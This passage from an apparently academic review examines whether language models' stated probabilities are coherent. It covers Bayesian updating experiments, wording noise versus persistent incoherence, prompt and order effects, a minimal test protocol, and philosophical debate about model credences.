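An earlier version of the benchmark, the June edition of *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), comes closer to a fair comparison because it changed the strategy game itself. The researchers edited saved games to switch a civilization's government to a republic or add 500 gold to its treasury, then let the games run on. All nine models tested had positive average gains when the prompt described the change, from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. The researchers call these tests demonstrations, and they didn't pair them with cases in which a model merely learns a fact.

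They also ran a placebo test on Claude Opus 4.5 to check whether the conditional wording alone affected its forecasts. With an empty condition, which changed nothing in the game, its Brier score was 0.165, compared with 0.169 for the plain question. With the real change to a republic, it was 0.360. The wording alone apparently had little effect. However, an average score can stay the same while individual forecasts change, so a stricter placebo test would compare the forecasts one by one. The 0.360 also doesn't show that the model moved by the right amount, since a higher Brier score is worse.

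### When the model has all the numbers

Models update far better when the prompt specifies the strength of the evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tests this with ProteinWorld, which generates fictional sciences with their own proteins, properties and experiments. A model starts from given probabilities for several classes of protein. It chooses an experiment, reads the result, revises its probabilities and repeats. A reference calculation applies Bayes' theorem to the same starting probabilities and results, so any difference between the calculated probabilities and the model's comes from the model's updating.

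The study measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the reference probability of each possibility, q is the model's, and the sum runs over all the possibilities. It is zero when the two agree. For a yes-or-no question where the reference gives 0.50, a model that answers 0.40 has a divergence of 0.02, and one that answers 0.01 has a divergence of 1.61. The measure is therefore hardest on a model that all but rules out something the evidence still supports, which the researchers consider the worse mistake in science.

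The models generally violated Bayes' theorem when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Recent models that reasoned step by step calculated the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. In versions of ProteinWorld that have no exact formula for the answer, models that could write and run code came close to the correct probabilities.

These results strongly suggest that language models can do Bayesian updating. But a model can only get the numbers for an invented protein from the prompt, so ProteinWorld mostly tests whether it can calculate correctly. As with Potash's supplied records, success there doesn't show that a model can judge the strength of evidence for itself.

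Reasoning may help less with that kind of judgement. Lee and colleagues ran their 24 models at the lowest reasoning setting, then repeated 200 of the strategy-game questions with seven models one setting higher. Five improved modestly, but all seven still did worse than a forecaster who always answered 0.50. Those questions involved no revealed facts, and the researchers also changed how they grouped the questions, so the effect of reasoning on updates in the game remains unknown.

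### Answers that move without relevant news

A coherent forecaster should not change its forecast without relevant new information. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested this on two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. The models answered questions from science quizzes, trivia and school mathematics, and stated how confident they were in each answer. The researchers then added a passage that supported the correct answer, contradicted it or belonged to a different question.

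On the science questions, a supporting passage raised GPT-4o's average confidence from 0.925 to 0.986. An irrelevant passage, taken from another question, should have made no difference, but it lowered the average to 0.861, slightly below the 0.875 after a passage contradicting the correct answer. GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence fell even more after an irrelevant passage, from 0.851 to 0.714.

GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence fell by almost exactly as much as its accuracy, which dropped from 67% to 53%. The passage was irrelevant to the question, but it made the model more likely to answer wrongly, and a model that could detect its own confusion would be right to become less confident. The drop in confidence is therefore not a clear failure. GPT-4o's drop is harder to justify, because its accuracy fell by only three points while its confidence fell by more than six.

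In *From Drift to Coherence*, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered the same multiple-choice commonsense question repeatedly, with its own earlier answers as the only new information. Each answer was a single letter, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of every option instead of estimating it from samples.

Under the martingale property, these probabilities shouldn't change on average. Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 0.60. If that rises to 0.70 after the model writes A but stays at 0.60 after it writes anything else, the average becomes 0.66, so the model's own answers are making it more confident in A on average.

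Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study by Falck and colleagues (2024), who found violations of the martingale property in artificial tasks such as generating random numbers and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. With ordinary questions, the violation seems to be mostly temporary. But a steady average doesn't prove that the property holds, because the probabilities in individual runs could still move in predictable ways that cancel out.

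The researchers suggest that the list of answers summarizes the model's own uncertainty but is too short at first to be very useful. In line with this, most of the early drift disappeared when they began the list with five answers the model had given independently. They also reduced the drift by training the model for consistency.

Drift complicates any experiment that asks for both answers in one conversation, as the strategy-game test did. By the time the model gives its second answer, it has read its own first answer and reasoning as well as the new fact. Some of the change in its answer may be a reaction to that earlier text, which could help explain the gains after irrelevant facts.

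### Supposing and learning the same fact

Zhao and colleagues compared people who learned a fact with people who only supposed it. The experiments on models described above compare answers before and after some news, or with and without an imposed change, but they don't also have the model suppose the same news in advance. The June version of ForecastBench-Sim lists a related idea as future work, which is to ask about one outcome under several conditions and test the answers against the rules of probability.

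The strategy game already has nearly everything that a machine version of Zhao and colleagues' experiment would need. For each pair of question and fact, an examiner would give the model the same report on the game in four separate conversations:

1. In the first, the examiner asks the question with no further information, which gives the unconditional answer.
2. In the second, the examiner asks the model to suppose it has learned the fact, which gives the conditional answer.
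3. In the third, the examiner states the fact as news, which gives the updated answer, and then asks how likely the news is to be true.
4. In the fourth, the examiner states a fact with no bearing on the question, to measure how much any news at all moves the answer.

The follow-up question in the third conversation lets the examiner allow for any doubts about the news, using Jeffrey's rule.

The prompts should also explain how the examiner chose the fact, using the same words whether the model is asked to suppose the fact or is told it is true. A model told only that a civilization changed its government might infer that the examiner would have mentioned any war. That inference would be sensible, like the one about the host in the Monty Hall problem, but it would make the updated answer differ from the conditional one for reasons unrelated to coherence. Choosing the fact at random from a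 fixed list, and telling the model so, would largely prevent this.

The number of questions needed is manageable. If the gap between the conditional and updated answers varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, about 200 independent pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.1. The 400 existing pairs come from only eight games and are not fully independent, so a study might need more games. It would also need to ask each question several times to separate a real gap from chance variation in the answers.

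The continuations supply the correct probability, so the examiner could also see which of the two answers was more accurate. That would show whether models resemble the students Zhao and colleagues studied, who answered more accurately after learning a fact than when supposing it.

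## How much inconsistency comes from wording and chance

Chance and wording can make a coherent model look incoherent. A residual combines several answers that each vary, so a few small shifts could explain much of the gap between 0.45 and 0.32. This variation distorts unsigned scores most. For example, an arbitrage profit can't be negative, so a model whose answers are coherent on average will still show a profit on most runs.

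### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

Potash deals with this by asking the same set of questions in three wordings and calculating a residual for each wording. If the three residuals scatter around zero, the model is unstable but may be coherent on average. If they are all well above zero or all well below it, the model's answers conflict under every wording he tried.

Suppose an examiner does this for the interest-rate questions and for a second set about an election, and finds these residuals in log-odds:

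| Questions | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.0225 |
| Election | 0.55 | −0.50 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.2775 |

The two sets would look equally incoherent if the examiner used only the first wording. To calculate each row's variance, the examiner adds up the squared differences from the row's mean and divides by two, one less than the number of wordings. The two variances average 0.15, and the square root of that average, 0.39, is the wording noise.

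For the persistent part, the examiner squares each row's mean, which gives 0.3025 and 0, and averages the two to get 0.151. This is still too high, because noise doesn't cancel completely over three wordings. The mean of three independent values keeps a third of their variance, so the examiner subtracts 0.15/3 = 0.05. That leaves 0.101, and the square root is 0.32. In symbols,

persistent residual = √(average of r̄² − σ²/3)

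where r̄ is a set's mean residual over the three wordings and σ² is the average variance. Potash counts a negative difference as zero. Without the subtraction, a perfectly coherent model with this much noise would seem to have a persistent residual of about √0.05 = 0.22.

When inconsistency remains after accounting for wording and chance, the direct answers may lean the same way on every set of questions, and an examiner could correct them by subtracting a constant. But no single correction will work if the conflicts differ in size and direction from one set to the next.

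Potash asked each wording only once, so his noise figure combines the effect of rewording with chance. An examiner who asked each wording five times could separate the two. The variance among answers to the same wording would measure chance, and the variance between the wordings' averages, minus a fifth of the chance variance, would measure the effect of rewording.

The other limit is that the method cannot separate persistent incoherence from the effects of phrasing that all three wordings share. All of Potash's conditional questions begin "Suppose you additionally learn, from a completely reliable check, the following". If that phrase raises a model's answers, it does so in all three wordings, and the method counts the increase as persistent incoherence.

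### Seven current models

The research organisation LawZero has proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would make predictions instead of pursuing goals. Its training would penalize inconsistent probabilities. This proposal led Potash to test how consistent ordinary models are without such training.

Each of his prompts contains some records from which the model has to infer a hidden fact. In one, several sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model must judge from a newspaper's track record whether its reporting is careful. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. It reports that the plant will stay open, so the correct probability of closure is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. These figures imply

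0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

which is also the correct direct answer. Other prompts use inspection logs for a faulty machine, tables of counts, or claims that combine several facts. Potash took the claims from HoVer, a fact-checking dataset, and had a model replace the real names with invented ones so that memory wouldn't help. Some prompts state every probability, while others use only words such as "usually".

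Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts, with each prompt sent in a separate call. The table gives residuals in log-odds. The mean residual is the average absolute value over 90 items in one wording, while the noise and persistent figures come from 83 comparisons in three wordings.

| Model | Mean residual | Wording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
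| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

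The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Wording noise was at least as large as the persistent residual in every model.

Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but Gemini's persistent residual is 0.28 and GLM's is 0.11. Potash concludes that averaging several answers would remove most of GLM's inconsistency but not Gemini's. But the intervals overlap a good deal, so the evidence for a real difference between the two models is weak. Noise also affects what a test can detect. GPT-6.1 Sol's small persistent residual is distinguishable from zero because the model's answers barely change with the wording, while Grok's larger residual is not.

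DeepSeek's persistent residual is higher than its mean residual because the model was almost exactly coherent on most items and far off on a few, and squaring gives those few more weight. A fixed correction would help little, because the conflicts varied from item to item in most models and the average bias was small. The bias also differed in direction between models, with Haiku's direct answers averaging 0.14 above the values implied by its other answers and Gemini's 0.11 below.

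Residuals were close to zero on the artificial puzzles that stated every number, where no model averaged more than 0.055. Some models had larger residuals on the HoVer claims even when every number was stated. Haiku averaged 0.38 and Grok 0.23, while GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.01. When the same kind of claim came with verbal descriptions, the averages ranged from 0.16 to 0.80. Vague wording can't be the only difficulty, because six of the seven models stayed at or below 0.11 on machine faults described in words. The HoVer claims also required the models to combine several linked facts.

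Larger residuals went with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this link follows from arithmetic alone. When the residual was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the residual was at most 0.1. A small residual is less informative, because even when it was at most 0.1, the error still averaged 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near the middle of the scale.

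Hard questions could also cause both errors and inconsistencies. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, and tests whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as the context grows. Consistency didn't improve with model size alone, but did improve with further training on code and mathematical text.

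Longer reasoning didn't make the models Potash tested more coherent. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, but they differ from the others in many other ways. It is better to compare each model's answers across the three wordings of the same question, because the difficulty stays the same. When a wording led a model to reason for longer, its answers were neither more nor less coherent, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13. All seven models reasoned before answering, so the result doesn't show how some reasoning compares with none.

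### How the prompt changes coherence

Andrews and Sarkar tested how far coherence depends on the text around a question. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock, measured in standard deviations, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges combine into 14 events, such as a return between −1 and 1, excluding the impossible and the certain event. They asked each question in a separate session. The study used 100 combinations of stock and date, with 365,100 elicitations in all.

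In one example, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities total 0.7833, less than the third, so an arbitrageur with $1 to stake could make a guaranteed profit of about $0.011.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B's answers could typically be made coherent by changing each by no more than about 0.2 percentage points, while Mistral's needed changes of up to 20 points. Even 0.002 is far above the 0.00005 that rounding could cause. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had clearly different profits and only 32 had clearly different Brier scores. Andrews and Sarkar haven't shown that the models would keep the same order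 under another prompt.

Questions about related events exposed more conflicts. When the researchers added questions about two stocks at once, such as whether both would rise sharply, an arbitrageur's profit against GPT-OSS-120B rose by 0.0024. Longer lists always give an arbitrageur more possible bets, so the researchers also compared lists of equal length. Profit was higher on lists with more closely connected events, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

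They then changed one feature of the prompt at a time, again for GPT-OSS-120B:

| Change | Effect on the profit |
|---|---|
| State how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count those frequencies itself, then apply judgement | Much higher |
| Name the company | Somewhat higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
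| Ask about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average up to five answers to the same question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant personal note | Higher for most of the seven notes |

The first two changes rely on the same information but had opposite effects, possibly because a model told to count 60 returns has to start again in every session and may count or adjust the figures differently each time. The experiment didn't test this explanation. Extra information about the company also made the answers less coherent, perhaps because the model weighed it differently from question to question.

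Averaging helped little because GPT-OSS-120B's answers varied little by chance. Over five runs, 95% of them were identical. But notes that had no bearing on the stock easily changed the answers. The most harmful were "my gut says the probability is around 70%" and "I'm feeling really optimistic about this". Remarks about morning coffee and a phone battery at 70% also raised the profit, and some irrelevant details raised it about tenfold.

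A note that appears in every prompt can still make the answers conflict. Suppose a model would give a probability of 0.40 to a rise and 0.60 to no rise, but the note mentions 70%, which pulls each answer a fifth of the way towards 0.70. The answers become 0.46 and 0.62, which add up to 1.08. Asking again or rewording the question wouldn't remove this conflict if the note stayed in place. Potash's method would count it as persistent incoherence.

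### Answer formats and question order

Repeating a question usually reveals less variation than rewording it. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave four models factual and mathematical questions in seven equivalent wordings and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, two answers differed in correctness more often when they came from different wordings than when they came from the same one. For Qwen-3 8B on one set, the rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% within a wording. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for disagreement. The study measured correctness, not stated probabilities, but the result suggests that repeating a single prompt will understate the noise.

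High agreement between repeats can also be misleading. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) collected three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variance was between responses and about 4% was due to chance. But 4% of the variance is a fifth of the standard deviation. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, repeats of the same forecast would vary by about 4 points, which is enough to hide a small residual.

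The answer format matters too. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) asked models whether one business model was better than another, using a yes-or-no answer, a five-point scale and a probability from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered "no" in the first format but leaned towards "yes" in the other two. The statement named the business models only as A and B, so the model had little basis for a settled opinion. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that changing the range of a scale used to score texts moved the scores by about a tenth of the scale on average.

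Models also favour round numbers, as *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found on the usual scale from 0 to 100. Rounding can create a residual even when a model's underlying answers are coherent. In the interest-rate case, rounding each answer to the nearest five points could make the direct answer and the implied value differ by almost 6 points, which is too little to explain a gap of 13. *Rescaling confidence* recommends a scale from 0 to 20, on which stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, but the coarser steps would make small residuals harder to interpret.

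Jhang compared asking a model for a single probability with asking it for five estimates and weights to average them. The single answers were often extreme, and a model that starts at 100% can't move up on supporting evidence. With five estimates, Qwen3-8B gave far fewer answers at or near 0 or 100%, but its average movement in the right direction fell from 18.6 points to 10.7. GPT-6.1 Sol's fell only from 25.3 to 22.8. Jhang also changed "Here is something else you learned" to "Someone said that", which reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of 15 model configurations. An examiner who used one format for conditional answers and another for updated ones could easily mistake the resulting difference for incoherence.

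A model's recommendations can also depend on how a prompt describes a risk. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) studied models' recommendations when prompts presented the same odds as gains or as losses. The recommendations were much less sensitive to this framing when the prompt stated the probabilities of both the good and the bad outcome.

Reading the probabilities that a model assigns to the words "yes" and "no" may not avoid these effects. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, tried this with the small model Qwen3-4B. For 17 of 18 pairs of questions, the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so they looked stable but carried almost no information about degrees of confidence. Changing which label stood for which answer also altered several results.

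Question order affects people as well as models. In a 1997 Gallup poll that Kang cites, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. In a coherence test, the risk is that a model will base a later answer on an earlier one.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, then did so again after learning that one of them had performed surgery. Either before or after these two questions, they estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, and almost always said that no nurses do. When Claude gave that estimate first, it put the probability that the surgeon was the doctor at 1.00 in all 210 sessions, the only value consistent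 with its estimate. When it gave the estimate last, the median was 0.95, so the inconsistency appeared only in that order.

Such effects aren't universal. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 for the probability of a draw and for the probability that the first player wins if there is no draw. Reversing the order of the questions made little difference to the payoffs calculated from the answers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small effects from the order and labels of answer options, but for GPT-5-mini the order effect reached 23 percentage points in one yes-or-no test. An examiner can't assume that a model is unaffected because a similar model was.

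### How models read "if"

A model may also not read the "if" in a conditional question as a supposition. The sentence "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" sounds wrong because the socks have nothing to do with the TV. But most televisions work, so the probability of a working TV is high when we suppose that Mark is wearing socks.

Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, used 144 conditionals set in 12 everyday scenes to test how models judge such sentences. In one task, the model read a supposition such as "Suppose Nicole sunbathes on the beach" and rated how likely she was to get sunburned. In two others, it rated the probability or the acceptability of the whole sentence, "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned". If models treated the probability of the sentence as a conditional probability, their probability rating would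 match their answer to the first task, and relevance would make no further difference.

The models' ratings of whole sentences didn't match their conditional answers. When the "if" clause was irrelevant, Llama 3.1 70B's rating rose only about 6.5 points for each 10-point rise in its conditional answer, and Qwen 2.5 72B's rose only 2. Qwen also rated sentences about 30 points higher when the first half supported the second, after allowing for the conditional answer. Llama 70B showed almost no such effect until the prompt included examples. People are sensitive to relevance too, but the researchers found that people combine it with probability more systematically than the models did. All four models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

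An examiner should therefore avoid asking "How likely is it that if the bank cuts rates, a recession will follow?", because the answer may partly reflect how connected the two events seem. Asking "Suppose you learned that the bank had cut rates; how likely is a recession?" comes closer to measuring the quantity in the equations.

A supposition can also bring in facts that the examiner never meant to test. "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up" implies that John has a sister. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 120 people with four models, including GPT-5, on 90 such sentences, and found that the models differed in how closely they followed human judgements. "Suppose the bank's new governor cuts rates" implies that the bank has a new governor. If the other questions don't mention the governor, the model answers them with different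 information.

Models seem better at distinguishing an imposed change from an observed one when the prompt is explicit. Potash's tables of counts included questions about charging a battery slowly "regardless of" its production line. The models' answers almost always agreed with the values implied by their other answers. The two clear exceptions were on a single item. DeepSeek gave 0.6735, exactly the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, although its other answers implied 0.605. GLM made the same kind of mistake about fast charging.

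### A minimal protocol

These results suggest four precautions for anyone who wants to attribute a residual to something deeper than wording or chance.

1. **Fix the wordings in advance.** The examiner writes at least three versions of each question and uses the same answer scale throughout. The versions should vary the phrase that introduces the supposition as well as the phrase "how likely". For a public event such as a rate cut, "suppose you learned" and "assume" should lead to the same answer. Personal remarks and example figures stay out of the prompt.
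2. **Use a separate session for every question.** Each session contains the same background information, in the same order, and assigns the model the same role.
3. **Repeat each wording.** Five samples per wording are enough for a first estimate of chance variation. The examiner calculates a residual from the average answers within each wording, then separates the noise from the persistent part.
4. **Include an irrelevant supposition.** The examiner asks, for example, how likely a recession is supposing that a museum abroad has changed its opening hours. The answer should equal the unconditional one.

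The last step shows how much of a residual comes from the act of supposing. If the model gives a recession a probability of 0.45 when asked directly but 0.36 while supposing the change in opening hours, then nine of the 13 percentage points between 0.45 and 0.32 appear even when the supposition has nothing to do with the economy. That leaves four points to explain. Testing several irrelevant facts is better than testing one, because the model might see a hint in any of them. As with the empty condition in the strategy-game test, the examiner should compare the answers question by question as well as on average.

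The interest-rate case takes 75 calls (five questions, each asked in three wordings and sampled five times per wording), and one irrelevant supposition adds 15. Potash paid about $4 for 1,590 prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol, so the 90 calls would cost about 22 cents at that rate. But one set of questions isn't enough to characterize a model. Potash's 83 comparisons gave an interval of 0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini's persistent residual, and halving its width would take roughly four times as many comparisons, or about 330.

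## Whether a model's stated probabilities report its beliefs

A coherence test compares answers that a model gives in separate sessions. An examiner who treats 0.45 and 0.32 as conflicting beliefs assumes that all the answers express one underlying state that doesn't change between sessions. If that assumption is false, the answers still conflict, and anyone who bets on all of them can still face a certain loss. But the model might not have contradictory beliefs, just as two newspapers can print conflicting forecasts without any forecaster contradicting themselves. Averaging over wordings and repeats can't show whether the answers share one state, because persistent incoherence could come from one inconsistent state or from the lack of a single state.

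### Three candidates for a credence

If a model does have a credence about a recession, researchers could look for it in three places.

- The model may write a number, such as "45%".
- Before the software picks each word, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). When the examiner asks whether a recession will follow, the probability of "yes" might indicate the model's confidence.
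- Researchers can train a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts a fact from the network's internal activations, and read off the probability it gives.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that models may plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive and existing methods don't measure them reliably. When a model states a probability, the number it writes is partly a matter of chance. Asking the same question many times gives a spread of answers, but the spread depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. A model that answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 will answer "yes" 69% of the time at 0.5 and 55% of the time at 2. Keeling and Street think a temperature of 1 distorts least, because developers typically train models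 at that setting. Even then, Keeling and Street see no established reason why the spread of answers should match the model's confidence.

Token probabilities raise a different problem, because they belong to words and credences belong to claims. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose a way to get from one to the other:

credence = assent / (assent + dissent)

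Here "assent" is the total probability of "yes", "sure" and other ways of agreeing, and "dissent" is the total probability of ways of disagreeing. If a model gives 0.30 to assent, 0.20 to dissent, 0.40 to "probably" and 0.10 to irrelevant replies, the formula gives a credence of 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, which leaves out the most likely reply. If "probably" counted as assent, the credence would be 0.70/0.90 = 0.78. Hofweber and colleagues exclude such words so that they can check whether a model's hedges match its credence. Keeling and Street reject any formula of this kind because "probably" expresses a real attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine it with "yes" in one number.

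The formula also assumes that a model says "yes" more often when it is more confident. But a forecaster who thinks a recession is 60% likely and must answer yes or no has good reason to say "yes" every time. That might be why Kang found yes-or-no probabilities so close to 0 or 1.

A probe uses a model's activations instead of its words. If it predicts a fact well, the activations must contain information about that fact. Keeling and Street point out that this information need not work like a belief or come in degrees.

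A model's token probabilities can also disagree with the numbers it writes. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave six models evidence about a coin with an unknown chance of heads. They compared each model's token probability of heads on the next toss with the number of heads it expected in the next 100 tosses. The two should match. When the prompt listed 64 tosses, each extra 10 percentage points of heads in the list raised Llama 3.1 8B's token probability by 7.4 points, but raised the expected number in the three smallest models by only 0.2 to 3.2 per hundred. A prompt that instead reported the chance of heads moved the expected number by at least half as much as it should have, but hardly changed Llama's token probability. One larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, used the list almost perfectly when estimating the expected number. An examiner who took one answer from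 tokens and another from written numbers could therefore find a conflict that wouldn't appear with either method alone.

A probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. If a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 before any tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). This gives 0.50 after one head in two tosses and also after 20 heads in 40. One more head raises the probability to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second. Two models that both give a recession a probability of 0.32 could also be right to react differently to the same news, so an examiner has to compare each model's update with that model's own conditional answers.

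Li and colleagues estimated this weight by adding new tosses and measuring how much the answer changed. Across nine models, 64 earlier tosses had the same weight as 20 to 53 new ones when the prompt listed them, and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. Larger models were no closer to 64. When models first wrote down the counts as part of their reasoning, the range narrowed to 58–67 for both kinds of prompt. Li and colleagues conclude that a model stores an answer without the evidence behind it, and recalculates how much new evidence should change that answer each time it rereads the text. In a coherence test, every prompt should therefore give the same background information in the same form.

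### When a model ought to be coherent

Even if a model has credences, there may be nothing wrong with incoherent ones. Hofweber and colleagues argue in five steps that whether incoherence is a fault depends on what developers trained the model to do.

1. A belief is defective if it is false. Other mental states are different: there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant.
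2. In a model trained only to predict text, the internal states have the job of predicting text. A false picture of the world that predicts the text well is doing its job, so it isn't a belief.
3. Further training can give these states a new job. If human raters reward truthful answers, truth becomes part of what the states are for, and some of them can be beliefs. Choosing the training text for its truth, or connecting the model to a camera, might have the same effect.
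4. The assent formula gives the strength of these beliefs.
5. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a better Brier score whatever happens. A system that aims at the truth therefore ought to be coherent.

They conclude that the norms of coherence apply to models trained to be truthful but not to models that have only learned to predict text. They call the latter arational, like a toaster, rather than irrational, because the norms don't apply to them. On this view, the base models that Imran and colleagues tested didn't break any norm by updating too little.

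The third step is the weakest. Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters reward what they believe to be true, and that these beliefs may not be close enough to the truth. Raters also reward answers for being helpful or concise. If truth is only one of several aims, the fifth step is somewhat weaker too, because a system's gains on another aim could outweigh a worse Brier score.

A mismatch is also hard to interpret when the norms do apply. The model learned from a huge amount of contradictory text, so its incoherent answers might come from learning that text well. Hofweber and colleagues say that isolating this cause would require models trained on text whose consistency researchers control.

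Hofweber and colleagues don't think the rule of conditionalization applies to most current models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. When developers edit a model or train it further, they change its beliefs from outside. Counterfactual-update questions partly avoid this objection. The examiner puts the news in the prompt and the model's weights stay the same, so the updated answer can count as a conditional probability, that of a recession given this text. Comparing it with the answer to "suppose you learned" then tests coherence at a single time, which Hofweber and colleagues do think a truthful model should have. They also accept that people get evidence by communicating with others, and a prompt is arguably a case of that.

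### One speaker or many

Some people think of a language model as an actor. It learned from many authors, and it may continue one prompt as a cautious economist would and another as a nervous investor would. An actor who says different things in two plays hasn't contradicted herself, and on this view a model's answers don't need to be consistent across sessions either.

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, show how consistent authors can produce an inconsistent model. They report that the model XLM-RoBERTa placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw. Three authors with consistent but partly mistaken views could lead to this result:

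- The first ranks the cities, from north to south, as Warsaw, Berlin, Paris.
- The second ranks them Berlin, Paris, Warsaw.
- The third ranks them Paris, Warsaw, Berlin.

Two authors out of three support each of the model's claims. Betz and Richardson trained small models on texts by simulated authors. The models' confidence in each sentence roughly followed the share of authors who accepted it, and the models' contradictions closely matched those in the authors' combined votes. It is not yet known how many of the contradictions in large models arise this way.

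Pooling can cause trouble with probabilities too, and conditional questions are especially good at exposing it. Suppose a model averages two coherent forecasters on every question:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cut | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| A recession supposing a cut | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A recession supposing no cut | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| A recession | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

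The averages imply a recession probability of 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.275, but the direct answer is 0.32. Someone who didn't know which forecaster to trust would avoid this conflict. They would treat a cut as evidence that A was right, so if they supposed a cut, they would put the probability of a recession at 0.52 instead of 0.40.

But averaging can't explain all the observed conflicts. Averages of coherent forecasts always give an event and its negation probabilities that sum to 1, but o1-mini failed more than half of Paleka and colleagues' checks of that rule. The probabilities could fail to sum to 1 if different speakers answered the questions about the event and its negation.

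One reply to the actor view is that an examiner can choose the role the model plays. If every prompt assigns the same role, as Andrews recommends, and gives the same background, a mismatch between answers is less likely to come from a change of speaker. It still could, because two speakers who fit the same role, such as two economists, can disagree. Hofweber and colleagues would reply that training for truthfulness gives a model an aim of its own, whatever voices it has learned. Someone who uses the answers to make decisions faces the same sure loss however many speakers produced them.

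A later experiment suggests that a model trained on text by many authors can form something closer to a single view. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained 60 small models from scratch on an artificial language that can only state the order of 200 items. Fifteen simulated authors with consistent beliefs wrote the text for each model. They measured a model's credence in a statement as the probability the model gave to the missing word that would complete the statement.

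After this first stage, the models' probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to about 1, but the models often broke a rule derived from the product rule. Averaging would produce the same pattern. Some models also violated more than 15% of the constraints that follow from the ordering, such as the rule that if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c. Betz and Richardson then had the models write texts starting from the models' own strong beliefs and trained them on those texts, which made their credences more coherent on most measures.

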